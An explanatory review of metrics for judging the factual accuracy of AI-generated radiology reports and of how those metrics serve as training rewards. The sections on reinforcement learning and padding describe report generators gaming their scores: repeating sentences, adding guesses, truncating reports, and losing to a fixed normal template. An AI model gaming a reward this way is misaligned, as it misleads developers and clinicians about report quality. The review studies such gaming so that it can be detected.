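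CRIMSON's strongest result comes from RadJudge, a set of 30 cases in which three radiologists agreed on how the candidates should rank. CRIMSON got all 30 right, and GREEN came second with 10. But the team behind CRIMSON built the cases to probe the problems that CRIMSON addresses, and three of them depend on patient context, which the other scores don't use.

The severity categories are also uncertain. When CRIMSON and a radiologist found the same type of error, they gave it the same severity in 75% to 82% of cases, depending on the radiologist. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories, but a difference of one category can halve an error's weight or remove it.

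### Sizes and doses

A comparison of facts can notice that two measurements differ without showing whether the difference matters. CRIMSON and RadMatch both use thresholds for this, but their thresholds don't always agree:

| Reference nodule | Candidate nodule | CRIMSON | RadMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 7 mm | Negligible: below 6 mm, a difference must exceed 2 mm | Major: the sizes fall on opposite sides of the 6 mm threshold for follow-up |
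| 30 mm | 25 mm | Significant: the difference exceeds 4 mm | No error: the difference does not exceed 20% |

The first case favours RadMatch's rule, since a doctor might order another scan for a 7 mm nodule but not for a 5 mm one.

Doses pose the same problem in visit notes. Suppose one note says that a patient with arthritis takes methotrexate every day instead of the usual once a week, and another lists a vitamin D dose of 1,000 units instead of 800. Each note has one wrong fact, but only the first is likely to kill someone. The thresholds in CRIMSON and RadMatch apply to imaging findings, so a score for visit notes would need separate limits for each drug.

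### The right facts with the wrong cause

Splitting a text into very small facts can remove the reasoning that connects them. Consider these two invented assessments:

- **Reference:** "Kidney injury due to dehydration. Also has heart failure."
- **Candidate:** "Kidney injury due to heart failure. Also has dehydration."

Suppose a reference text attributes a patient's kidney injury to dehydration, the candidate text attributes it to heart failure, and both mention all three conditions. If the extractor lists only the conditions, the two lists match and F1 is 1. Yet the reference suggests giving the patient fluids, while the candidate may lead a doctor to remove them. Extracting "kidney injury due to dehydration" as one claim would reveal the difference.

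Some radiology scores cover part of this problem. RadGraph's "suggestive of" relation can link an opacity to pneumonia, and CRIMSON penalises a diagnosis that is too strong or too weak for the finding behind it. Neither evaluates the reasoning behind a treatment plan.

### The negative finding that answers the question

After inserting a catheter into a large vein near the lung, a doctor may order an X-ray to check that the needle hasn't punctured the lung. If the reference report is "Catheter in good position. No pneumothorax", a candidate that says only "Catheter in good position" leaves out the sentence that answers the doctor's question.

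CRIMSON gives that candidate a perfect score because it ignores normal findings. Baharoon and colleagues exclude them because radiologists differ in how many they list, and a generator could otherwise raise its score by adding routine statements. RadMatch keeps normal findings and ranks them by their relevance to the reason for the scan, so it can count this omission as serious.

The choice affects many reports. In one collection of mostly normal chest X-rays, about half of the reference findings that RadMatch rated significant were negative findings of this kind.

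### Has the finding changed?

For a patient with a known tumour, the most important word in a report may be "larger". The first scores for change looked for such words. *Learning to Exploit Temporal Structure for Biomedical Vision-Language Processing* (2023) introduced temporal entity matching, which compares the words in two reports with a list that a radiologist reviewed. As *RECAP* (2023) shows, the list includes "bigger", "improved", "stable" and "worse". Over a whole collection of reports:

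precision = shared change words / change words in the candidates

recall = shared change words / change words in the references

The temporal score is an F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Libra* (2024) uses a similar score and gives an example in which the reference reports a worsened effusion. If the candidate says only that the effusion "is noted again" instead of reporting that it worsened, the temporal score falls from 1 to 0, but RadGraph F1 falls only from 0.86 to 0.80.

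Scoring descriptions of change by matching words can miss errors and penalize correct wording. If the reference says that the effusion is larger and the pneumothorax smaller, a candidate that swaps them has the same change words and scores 1. *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (2025) criticizes these scores for not tying a change to its location. Word matching also treats "bigger" and "larger" as different. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) calls keyword matching too rigid to capture every description of change.

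### Rad-Δ: attach each change to a finding

Patel and Liu (2026), in *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI*, address both problems with a score called Rad-Δ. It works in four steps:

1. RadGraph-XL extracts the entities and relations from both reports.
2. A second model estimates whether each observation is new, worsened, improved, stable or resolved, or has no stated change.
3. The program groups linked entities into findings, so "enhancing", "lesion" and "larger" belong together. It then pairs the findings in the two reports by body part and shared words.
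4. For each pair, it compares the probabilities of the six labels.

agreement = 1 - half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities

Suppose the model gives the reference lesion a 90% chance of "worsened" and 10% of "stable", and the candidate lesion an 80% chance of "improved" and 20% of "stable". The differences are 0.9 for "worsened", 0.8 for "improved" and 0.1 for "stable", so agreement is 1 - 1.8 / 2 = 0.10. A change that appears in only one report scores 0, and the report's score is the average across changes.

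Patel and Liu tested whether scores could tell reports with a wrong change from reports with harmless edits. These are the AUCs for brain MRI, where 0.5 is chance:

| Edits | Hospital | Rad-Δ | Best other score | RadGraph-XL F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted errors and synonym swaps | Same as in training | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Scripted errors and synonym swaps | Different | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
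| Errors and paraphrases by a language model | Same as in training | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Errors and paraphrases by a language model | Different | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

The zeros mean that RadGraph-XL F1 scored the wrong report higher than the faithful paraphrase in more than 99% of comparisons. Rad-Δ did much better, but its 0.56 is barely above chance, and real generators routinely paraphrase.

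On 979 pairs of chest X-rays, Rad-Δ's labels agreed with radiologist-verified labels with a kappa of 0.89. This is strong evidence that Rad-Δ can read a change from a single report, but it doesn't test the comparison between two reports. Patel and Liu also report an AUC of 0.87 on generated brain MRI reports, measured against the judgments of language models rather than human readers.

### Most findings are stable

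An average score can hide poor performance on change because most comparisons report no change. *STRIVE* (2026) found 3,275 statements about change in the reference reports of a chest X-ray test set. Of these, 2,219 were "stable" and only 87 were "resolved". A program that labelled every statement "stable" would be right 68% of the time. *STRIVE* therefore computes F1 separately for each of the five labels and averages the results, so that program would score only 0.16.

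One version of the report generator in *TIM* (2026) had an average F1 of 0.78 for change, but its F1 was 0.85 for stable findings, 0.52 for improvement and 0.30 for worsening. The plain average of those three is 0.56, so the published average presumably gives common labels more weight. *TIM* also infers change from the CheXbert labels of the earlier and later reports. An effusion that doubles in size has the same label in both, so this method probably treats it as stable.

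One label per finding may not be enough. In *CheXTemporal* (2026), 258 of 1,497 combinations of an image pair and a finding had more than one correct label, because the finding changed differently in different parts of the chest.

### Scores that use image regions

Another group of scores compares where the two reports place a finding on the image. Mahmood, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Automated Radiology Report Quality Through Fine-Grained Phrasal Grounding of Clinical Findings*, draw a box around the body part that each report names. For two findings of the same kind, they compute the *intersection over union* (IoU):

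IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside either box

mean IoU = 2 × sum of the IoUs of matched findings / (reference findings + candidate findings)

report score = (F1 of the findings + mean IoU) / 2

If the reference places an opacity in the left lower lobe and the candidate places it in the left lung, the lobe's box might cover half of the lung's box, for an IoU of 0.5. If the candidate instead places it in the right lung, the IoU would be 0. The score can therefore penalize an imprecise location less than the wrong side.

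Mahmood and colleagues planted errors in 500 reports. Wrong locations changed their own score by 0.40 and RadGraph F1 by 0.15, while wrong severities changed their score by 0.39 and RadGraph F1 by 0.09. They didn't compare their score with radiologists' judgments, so it is unclear whether its larger changes are an improvement.

The paper's ranking of three report generators also needs correcting, because the column labelled F1 in the final comparison repeats precision values from another table. With the paper's actual F1 values, the second- and third-placed generators swap places.

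Boxes placed on the image from the body parts named in the text don't show that the abnormality is there. RadFact has a version for generators that draw their own boxes. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025) describes its three precisions: the share of sentences that the reference supports, the share of those supported sentences that also have the right location, and the share of all sentences with boxes that pass both tests. If the reference supports 6 of 10 sentences with boxes, and 3 of those 6 have the right location, the precisions are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3.

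The criteria for a correct location can be loose. *EviGround-CT* (2026) accepts a region on a chest CT scan if its IoU with the reference region is at least 0.10 or their centres are within 30 mm. A mark centred 25 mm from the centre of a 6 mm nodule would pass even if it did not touch the nodule.

### When the reference is silent or wrong

Suppose an X-ray shows a moderate effusion and a nodule, but the radiologist who wrote the reference report missed the nodule. A generated report that mentions both is better than the reference. CRIMSON adds 0.5 for the effusion and subtracts 0.5 for the nodule because it isn't in the reference, so the report scores 0, the same as one that calls the X-ray normal.

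RadMatch also treats any finding the reference doesn't mention as absent, so it would count the nodule as an error. CRIMSON gives benign findings zero weight, which prevents some unfair penalties, such as for age-related spine changes that the radiologist chose not to mention, but doesn't help with a missed nodule. If the reference contains a false finding, a candidate that repeats it gets full credit under either method.

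Image regions don't solve this problem if they come from the reference. *EviGround-CT* averages its overlap measures only over findings that match one in the reference, so correctly marking a nodule that the radiologist missed would not improve them. Someone would have to look at the image again to confirm that the nodule is there.

### Radiologists disagree about which errors matter

Severity weights assume that clinicians can agree on severity, but the annotations of MetricEval-BodyCT show that this is difficult. For this dataset, *RadMatch* collected 300 candidate reports, half for chest CT and half for CT of the abdomen and pelvis. Two radiologists from a group of four independently read each candidate and marked as significant any error that would change treatment or follow-up.

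The radiologists logged 1,582 errors and rated only 29% as significant, although the language model that planted errors in the candidate texts was instructed to make every error significant. Hallucinations made up 57% of the errors, and the radiologists considered 71% of those insignificant, often because the invented finding was benign.

Kendall's tau between the two readers was 0.69 for total errors, but only 0.40 for significant errors (95% interval 0.31 to 0.49). Part of the drop may come from small counts, because readings averaged fewer than one significant error each, so changing one label can easily change the order of two reports. But the gap is large enough to suggest real disagreement about what would affect a patient's care.

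Agreement was higher on RadPref's chest X-rays, at 0.77 for significant errors and 0.89 for all errors. This may be partly because RadPref's radiologists assigned findings to defined levels of urgency, but the reports were also shorter and probably differed more in quality.

For CT, this makes small differences between severity-based scores hard to interpret. RadMatch's tau of 0.45 with the significant error counts is slightly higher than the readers' agreement with each other. That doesn't make it better than a radiologist, because a consistent program can agree with two inconsistent readers more than they agree with each other. Averaging across more readers would give a steadier target, and publishing the total error count beside the weighted score would show how much the result depends on judgments of severity.

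The weights are partly a policy choice. In CRIMSON, the penalty is 1.5 for missing three actionable findings and 1 for missing one urgent finding. If actionable findings had a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the penalty for the three omissions would be 0.9, which is less than the penalty for the urgent one. Which order is right can't be determined from the annotations, because the radiologists marked errors only as significant or insignificant.

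Correlation is also a poor test of whether a score catches the rarest and most dangerous errors. Counting only the errors that RadMatch rated critical lowered its tau with the radiologists' significant errors on CT from 0.45 to 0.15. Most reports presumably had no critical errors, so the count could not rank them. A score could miss every tension pneumothorax and still correlate well with radiologists' error counts. Developers therefore need to check such cases separately, using pairs of reports that differ only in the urgent finding.

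## Does a higher score mean a better text generator?

A higher score does not necessarily mean a better text generator. A generator can raise its score by repeating itself, guessing, or leaving out anything difficult, and training on the score can encourage all three. Even if a generator does none of these, a score that seems good may be no higher than that of a text written without looking at the patient's image.

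### From score to training reward

Report generators normally learn by predicting the next word of physicians' reports. This kind of training may penalise a wrong side no more than an unusual synonym. With *reinforcement learning*, a program can instead train the generator on a score for the whole report. In 2022, Delbrouck and colleagues used RadGraph for this, after a first stage of ordinary training:

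1. The generator writes a report for a chest X-ray, picking each word partly at random.
2. A program extracts the document graph and computes its F1 against the reference graph. This is the reward.
3. The program subtracts a baseline, which is the reward that the generator's reports typically get.
4. If the difference is positive, the program makes that report more likely. If it is negative, the program makes it less likely.

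In symbols:

gradient of the loss = -(reward - baseline) × gradient of log(probability of the report)

If the reward is 0.40 and the baseline is 0.30, training makes the whole report more likely, including any false sentence in it. The generator needs many reports to learn which sentences raise the score.

The researchers tried all three variants of the RadGraph score as rewards. These are the results on the Boston test set, out of 100:

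| Training | RadGraph, partial | RadGraph, complete | CheXbert F1, five conditions | factENTNLI | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 20.2 | 15.3 | 44.8 | 26.8 | 10.5 |
| Simple variant as reward | 32.5 | 21.5 | 59.4 | 42.7 | 11.4 |
| Partial variant as reward | 34.7 | 23.5 | 62.2 | 43.3 | 11.4 |
| Complete variant as reward | 31.6 | 23.8 | 51.4 | 40.9 | 11.6 |

The gains on CheXbert F1 and factENTNLI are encouraging because neither score was part of the reward. But the training signal gave RadGraph and BERTScore equal weight (0.495 each), with the remaining 0.01 for ordinary next-word training. The study has no run with BERTScore alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from RadGraph.

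Delbrouck and colleagues mixed the rewards because a reward based only on entities encourages ungrammatical text. Their example of such text begins "left lower right base uper opacities".

The strictest reward was also a poor choice, because it raised the complete score by only 0.3 points more than the partial reward did and left CheXbert F1 10.8 points lower.

Training with the partial reward made the generator worse at reporting uncertain findings. It reproduced none of the entities that the references marked as uncertain, down from 3%, and it stated about 30% of them as definitely present or absent. Because uncertain findings are rare, this loss hardly affects the average score.

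In one of the paper's hand-picked examples, the generator trained with reinforcement learning contradicts itself by reporting a small right pleural effusion and then ruling out pleural effusion. This report received a reward of 22.2%, while the report from the generator before reinforcement learning, which said only that nothing had changed, received 0%.

Two radiologists also compared up to 100 pairs of generated reports while looking at the X-rays. Each pair had one report from the generator trained on RadGraph and one from an earlier generator trained on factENTNLI. On average, both radiologists preferred the RadGraph generator, though not consistently. The comparison left out reports from before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether radiologists would prefer the new ones.

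### The earlier entity reward

That rival came from *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, which used factENT and factENTNLI as rewards, again alongside BERTScore and next-word training. The researchers added factENTNLI's contradiction check to stop the generator from reporting too much disease in order to match entities.

Delbrouck and colleagues' main result is a gain of 22.1 points, or 63.9%, in F1 for clinical findings. In their comparison table, another team's generator scored 34.6, the new generator scored 44.7 with ordinary training, and reinforcement learning raised that to 56.7. Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for about 12 of the 22 points, and the rest comes from a better starting model. Both entity rewards reached 56.7, so the contradiction check made no difference on this measure.

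### Newer rewards

Many recent projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the generator writes several reports for the same image and the program compares each report's reward with the group's average. *RadHiera* (2025) rewards several levels of the report, partly to keep the findings and the impression consistent. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes other reward designs, including one that uses a clinical quality score directly.

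*Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* compares four rewards by training the same generator, RadVLM, with each. GLEU is a word-overlap score similar to BLEU. Lower RadCliQ scores are better.

| Reward | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | RadCliQ | Average length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 | 1.14 | 207 |
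| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 0.86 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 0.93 | 206 |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 33.7 | 0.92 | 209 |
| RadGraph F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 1.20 | 93 |

With RadGraph F1 as the only reward, the reports shrank to less than half their length and every other score got worse. Even RadGraph F1 rose less than it did with a word-overlap reward. This may be partly because the researchers trained on the complete variant but reported the partial one, so the score they optimised may have risen more. The 2022 study used the complete variant without a similar decline, presumably because BERTScore supplied half of its reward.

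*REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) used BLEU as the reward and still reached a RadGraph F1 12.8% above the previous best method. But RadGraph also influenced the training, because the program regularly restarted from the version with the best validation score, which included RadGraph F1.

The problem also appears in CT. *Astra* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved clinical scores, but the results depended strongly on the choice of reward. With the model-based reward Rate-Score (presumably RaTEScore), word-overlap scores fell substantially, which the researchers took as a sign that the generator was gaming the reward. This is suggestive at best, since word overlap would also fall if the generator found correct new wording.

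### Reports 2.5 times as long

In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) used GREEN scores to train CheXagent, which generates X-ray reports. CheXagent wrote four reports for each X-ray, and GREEN scored each one against the reference, using a language model to find errors and matching findings. The researchers then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring reports and trained CheXagent to be more likely to write the higher-scoring one.

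With the training settings that gave the highest GREEN score, the average report grew from 55.8 to 140.2 words, while the radiologists' reports averaged 58.4. Most of the added text was repetition, word for word or in meaning. The better and worse reports in the training pairs differed in average length by only 6.9%, so training seems to have greatly amplified a small length bias.

Hein and colleagues then divided the score by the excess length:

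length-controlled GREEN = GREEN / the larger of 1 and (candidate words / reference words)

A report twice as long as the reference therefore loses half its score, even if its extra findings are all correct. When this version was used to choose the training settings, the average length fell to 68.7 words. The training pairs still came from ordinary GREEN, so the correction affected only the choice of settings.

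Training this generator with GREEN raised its average CheXbert score on the test set from 47.9 to 51.4, but the same method with BERTScore raised it further, to 53.7. For the newer CheXagent-2, GREEN worked better, raising the average from 55.1 to 56.4, while BERTScore left it at 55.0. CheXagent-2's reports also grew from 46.8 to 60.9 words, but this brought them closer to the length of the radiologists' reports, so it isn't clear evidence of gaming.

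Only one radiologist reviewed the reports, and only for three cases. In the first, the newly trained CheXagent-2 corrected two errors, a false statement that the lungs were clear and a missed pair of effusions. The researchers acknowledge that larger studies with radiologists are needed.

### What padding does to each formula

GREEN divides the number of matched findings by the sum of matched findings and significant errors. A report with two of each scores 0.50. If the report repeats both matched findings and the judge counts them again, its score rises to 4/6, or 0.67.

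Other formulas respond differently. Suppose the reference has five facts and the candidate makes four statements, two of which are right. The error count below is the number of missing facts plus false statements.

| Candidate | Recall | F1 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.44 | 5 |
| Repeats both correct statements | 0.40 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Adds four guesses, one of them right | 0.60 | 0.46 | 7 |

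Repeating statements raises F1 only if the scoring program counts each repeat when it computes precision. A program that removes duplicates first, as MEDCON does, would leave F1 at 0.44.

Guessing is harder to prevent because both recall and F1 can reward it. Adding a statement never lowers recall, so a generator scored only on recall can guess without penalty. F1 is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of facts in the two texts. A new guess with probability *p* of being right adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the expected F1 whenever *p* is greater than F1/2. At an F1 of 0.25, any guess with more than a one in eight chance of being right raises the expected score.

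When the score is an error count, a correct guess removes one omission and a wrong guess adds one false finding, so guessing lowers the expected count only if *p*, the probability that the guess is correct, is above one half. The same rules apply to deleting statements. Strict matching makes detailed statements less likely to match, so removing them can raise F1. This may be why RadVLM's reports became so short.

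*RadMatch* tested the effect of padding on the 200 ReXVal candidate reports. Repeating each report raised its GREEN score by 0.08 on average, while RadMatch's error count stayed the same for 94.5% of the reports. Adding three hedged abnormal findings lowered GREEN by 0.32 and added 2.3 errors to RadMatch's count. Adding five generic normal statements added only 0.08 errors, because RadMatch doesn't penalise normal statements that the reference leaves out.

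### A report written without the image

Counting errors discourages padding, but a report that says little can also score well. *RadMatch* therefore compared report generators with a fixed template of normal findings. The researchers built one template for each dataset from common wording in its normal training reports and used the same text for every patient. A radiologist could start from such a template and edit it, so a useful generator should do better than the template.

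Most CT generators did worse than the template. The study tested 13 of them on up to four datasets, for 41 runs in total. In 38 runs, the generator made significantly more clinically significant errors than the template. Two runs were significantly better than the template, and one was about the same. For chest X-rays, 6 of 30 runs beat the template.

The table shows average significant errors per report. "Missed" includes findings that the report contradicts.

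| Dataset | Text | Missed | Unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin-CT, abdomen | Normal template | 5.34 | 0.00 | 5.34 |
| | nnFoundationViT | 4.07 | 1.31 | 5.38 |
| | Merlin | 4.98 | 1.52 | 6.50 |
| CT-RATE, chest | Normal template | 1.85 | 0.26 | 2.11 |
| | NV-Reason-CT | 1.29 | 0.38 | 1.67 |
| MIMIC-CXR, chest X-ray | Normal template | 2.48 | 0.05 | 2.53 |
| | CheXagent-2 | 1.45 | 0.63 | 2.08 |

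On the abdominal scans, nnFoundationViT missed 1.27 fewer findings per report than the template but added 1.31 unsupported ones. It conveyed 24.5% of the significant findings, compared with 1% for the template. Many radiologists might prefer nnFoundationViT's drafts, even though the error counts are almost equal. An empty report had 5.40 errors, fewer than every generator on that dataset except nnFoundationViT.

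The result therefore depends on treating a missed finding and an unsupported one as equally bad. If an unsupported finding counts half as much as a missed one, 7 of the 41 CT runs beat the template, and if it counts a quarter as much, 13 do. But the template keeps its advantage over most of these generators at both weights.

The reference reports may also omit real findings, in which case some "unsupported" statements are true. On the two CT datasets where no generator came close to the template, the best generator would match it only if between 43% and 69% of its unsupported findings no longer counted as errors. On Merlin-CT, 3% would be enough. Also, 27 of the 41 runs used generators on datasets they had not been trained on, and all 27 did worse than the template.

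Without this comparison, other scores can be very misleading. RadGraph F1 and GREEN both ranked the template above every generator on three of the four CT datasets. Much of a typical report describes normal findings, so a text that describes only normal findings can match a lot of the reference. CheXbert F1 ranked the template last on both chest CT datasets, presumably because a normal report contains almost none of the diseases that this score counts.

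The choice of score could lead a developer to reject the best system. On CT-RATE, NV-Reason-CT had the fewest significant errors, but its ROUGE-L was 0.250, against 0.448 for the template.

The template's error count also shows how hard a dataset is. The template averages 0.38 significant errors per report on IU X-ray, a collection of mostly normal chest X-rays, and 5.34 on Merlin-CT. A generator that averaged two errors per report would be much worse than the template on IU X-ray but much better on Merlin-CT.

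### ReXrank: does the order depend on the score?

Public rankings let anyone see such comparisons, but they still need a main score. *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) ranks 16 chest X-ray report generators on four datasets. One dataset, ReXGradient, is a private collection of 10,000 studies from 67 US sites, so its test data is hard to train on. The ranking shows eight scores but by default orders the generators by 1/RadCliQ, so that higher is better.

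The order can change a great deal with the score. These are the six generators that wrote both findings and impressions for IU X-ray:

| Generator | 1/RadCliQ | Rank | GREEN | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | 1.45 | 1 | 0.66 | 4 |
| CheXpertPlus_CheX_MIMIC | 1.28 | 2 | 0.69 | 2 |
| RadFM | 1.23 | 3 | 0.64 | 5 |
| CheXpertPlus_MIMIC | 1.13 | 4 | 0.68 | 3 |
| CheXpertPlus_CheX | 1.01 | 5 | 0.71 | 1 |
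| GPT-4V | 0.68 | 6 | 0.40 | 6 |

GREEN and 1/RadCliQ rank 8 of the 15 pairs of generators the same way and 7 in opposite ways, so Kendall's tau is 0.07. Some of the GREEN differences are within the margin of error (about 0.02 for each of the top five), but the gap between CheXpertPlus_CheX and MedVersa is probably not due to chance. On ReXGradient, tau for the same six generators is 0.80, and MedVersa comes first on 1/RadCliQ and ties for first on GREEN.

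Rankings on ReXGradient also change a lot depending on the metric. Among the 16 generators that wrote findings, GPT-4V ranks fifteenth by 1/RadCliQ and sixth by GREEN. Its BLEU score is very low, so its unusual wording may explain part of the difference.

A second score can also reveal a possible mistake in the table. MAIRA-2 ranks third on IU X-ray findings by 1/RadCliQ but fifteenth by GREEN, with a score of 0.19. Its GREEN score on ReXGradient is 0.53, close to the best, and in *RadMatch*'s later test it made the fewest significant errors of any generator on IU X-ray. A technical fault in the GREEN run seems a more likely explanation for the low score than a real failure on an easy dataset.

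ReXrank's overall ranking uses the average of 1/RadCliQ across the four datasets, so the 590 IU X-ray studies have as much weight as the 10,000 in ReXGradient. But IU X-ray has more influence on the ranking because its findings scores range more widely, from 0.49 to 1.46, compared with 0.51 to 1.01 on ReXGradient.

Once a main score is public, developers can also train their generators to improve it. RadVLM, trained directly on RadCliQ, improved from 1.14 to 0.86 on that metric, which would raise its ranking score, 1/RadCliQ, by about a third, from 0.88 to 1.16. Its GREEN score, which was not part of the reward, rose by 12%, so the generator did improve, but by less than the ranking score would suggest.

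### Checks before using a score

Before using a fact score to choose or train a generator, developers should:

1. Compare it with clinicians' judgments on reports from similar generators, including different reports for the same patient. Agreement on reports retrieved from other patients is not enough.
2. Score a normal template, an empty text and another patient's report on the same test set. If any of these beats the generators, the score needs another look before anyone interprets their ranking.
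3. Repeat correct statements, add guesses and delete correct findings. None of these changes should improve the score.
4. Compute the uncertainty in the *difference* between two generators on the same patients, and check whether a different kind of score gives the same order.
5. During training, track report length, uncertain findings and rare urgent findings, as well as at least one score that shares no component with the reward.
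6. Ask clinicians to compare reports from before and after training, with the image available and without telling them which is which.

If the generator is meant to save radiologists time, developers should also test whether radiologists can correct its drafts faster than they can edit the normal template.
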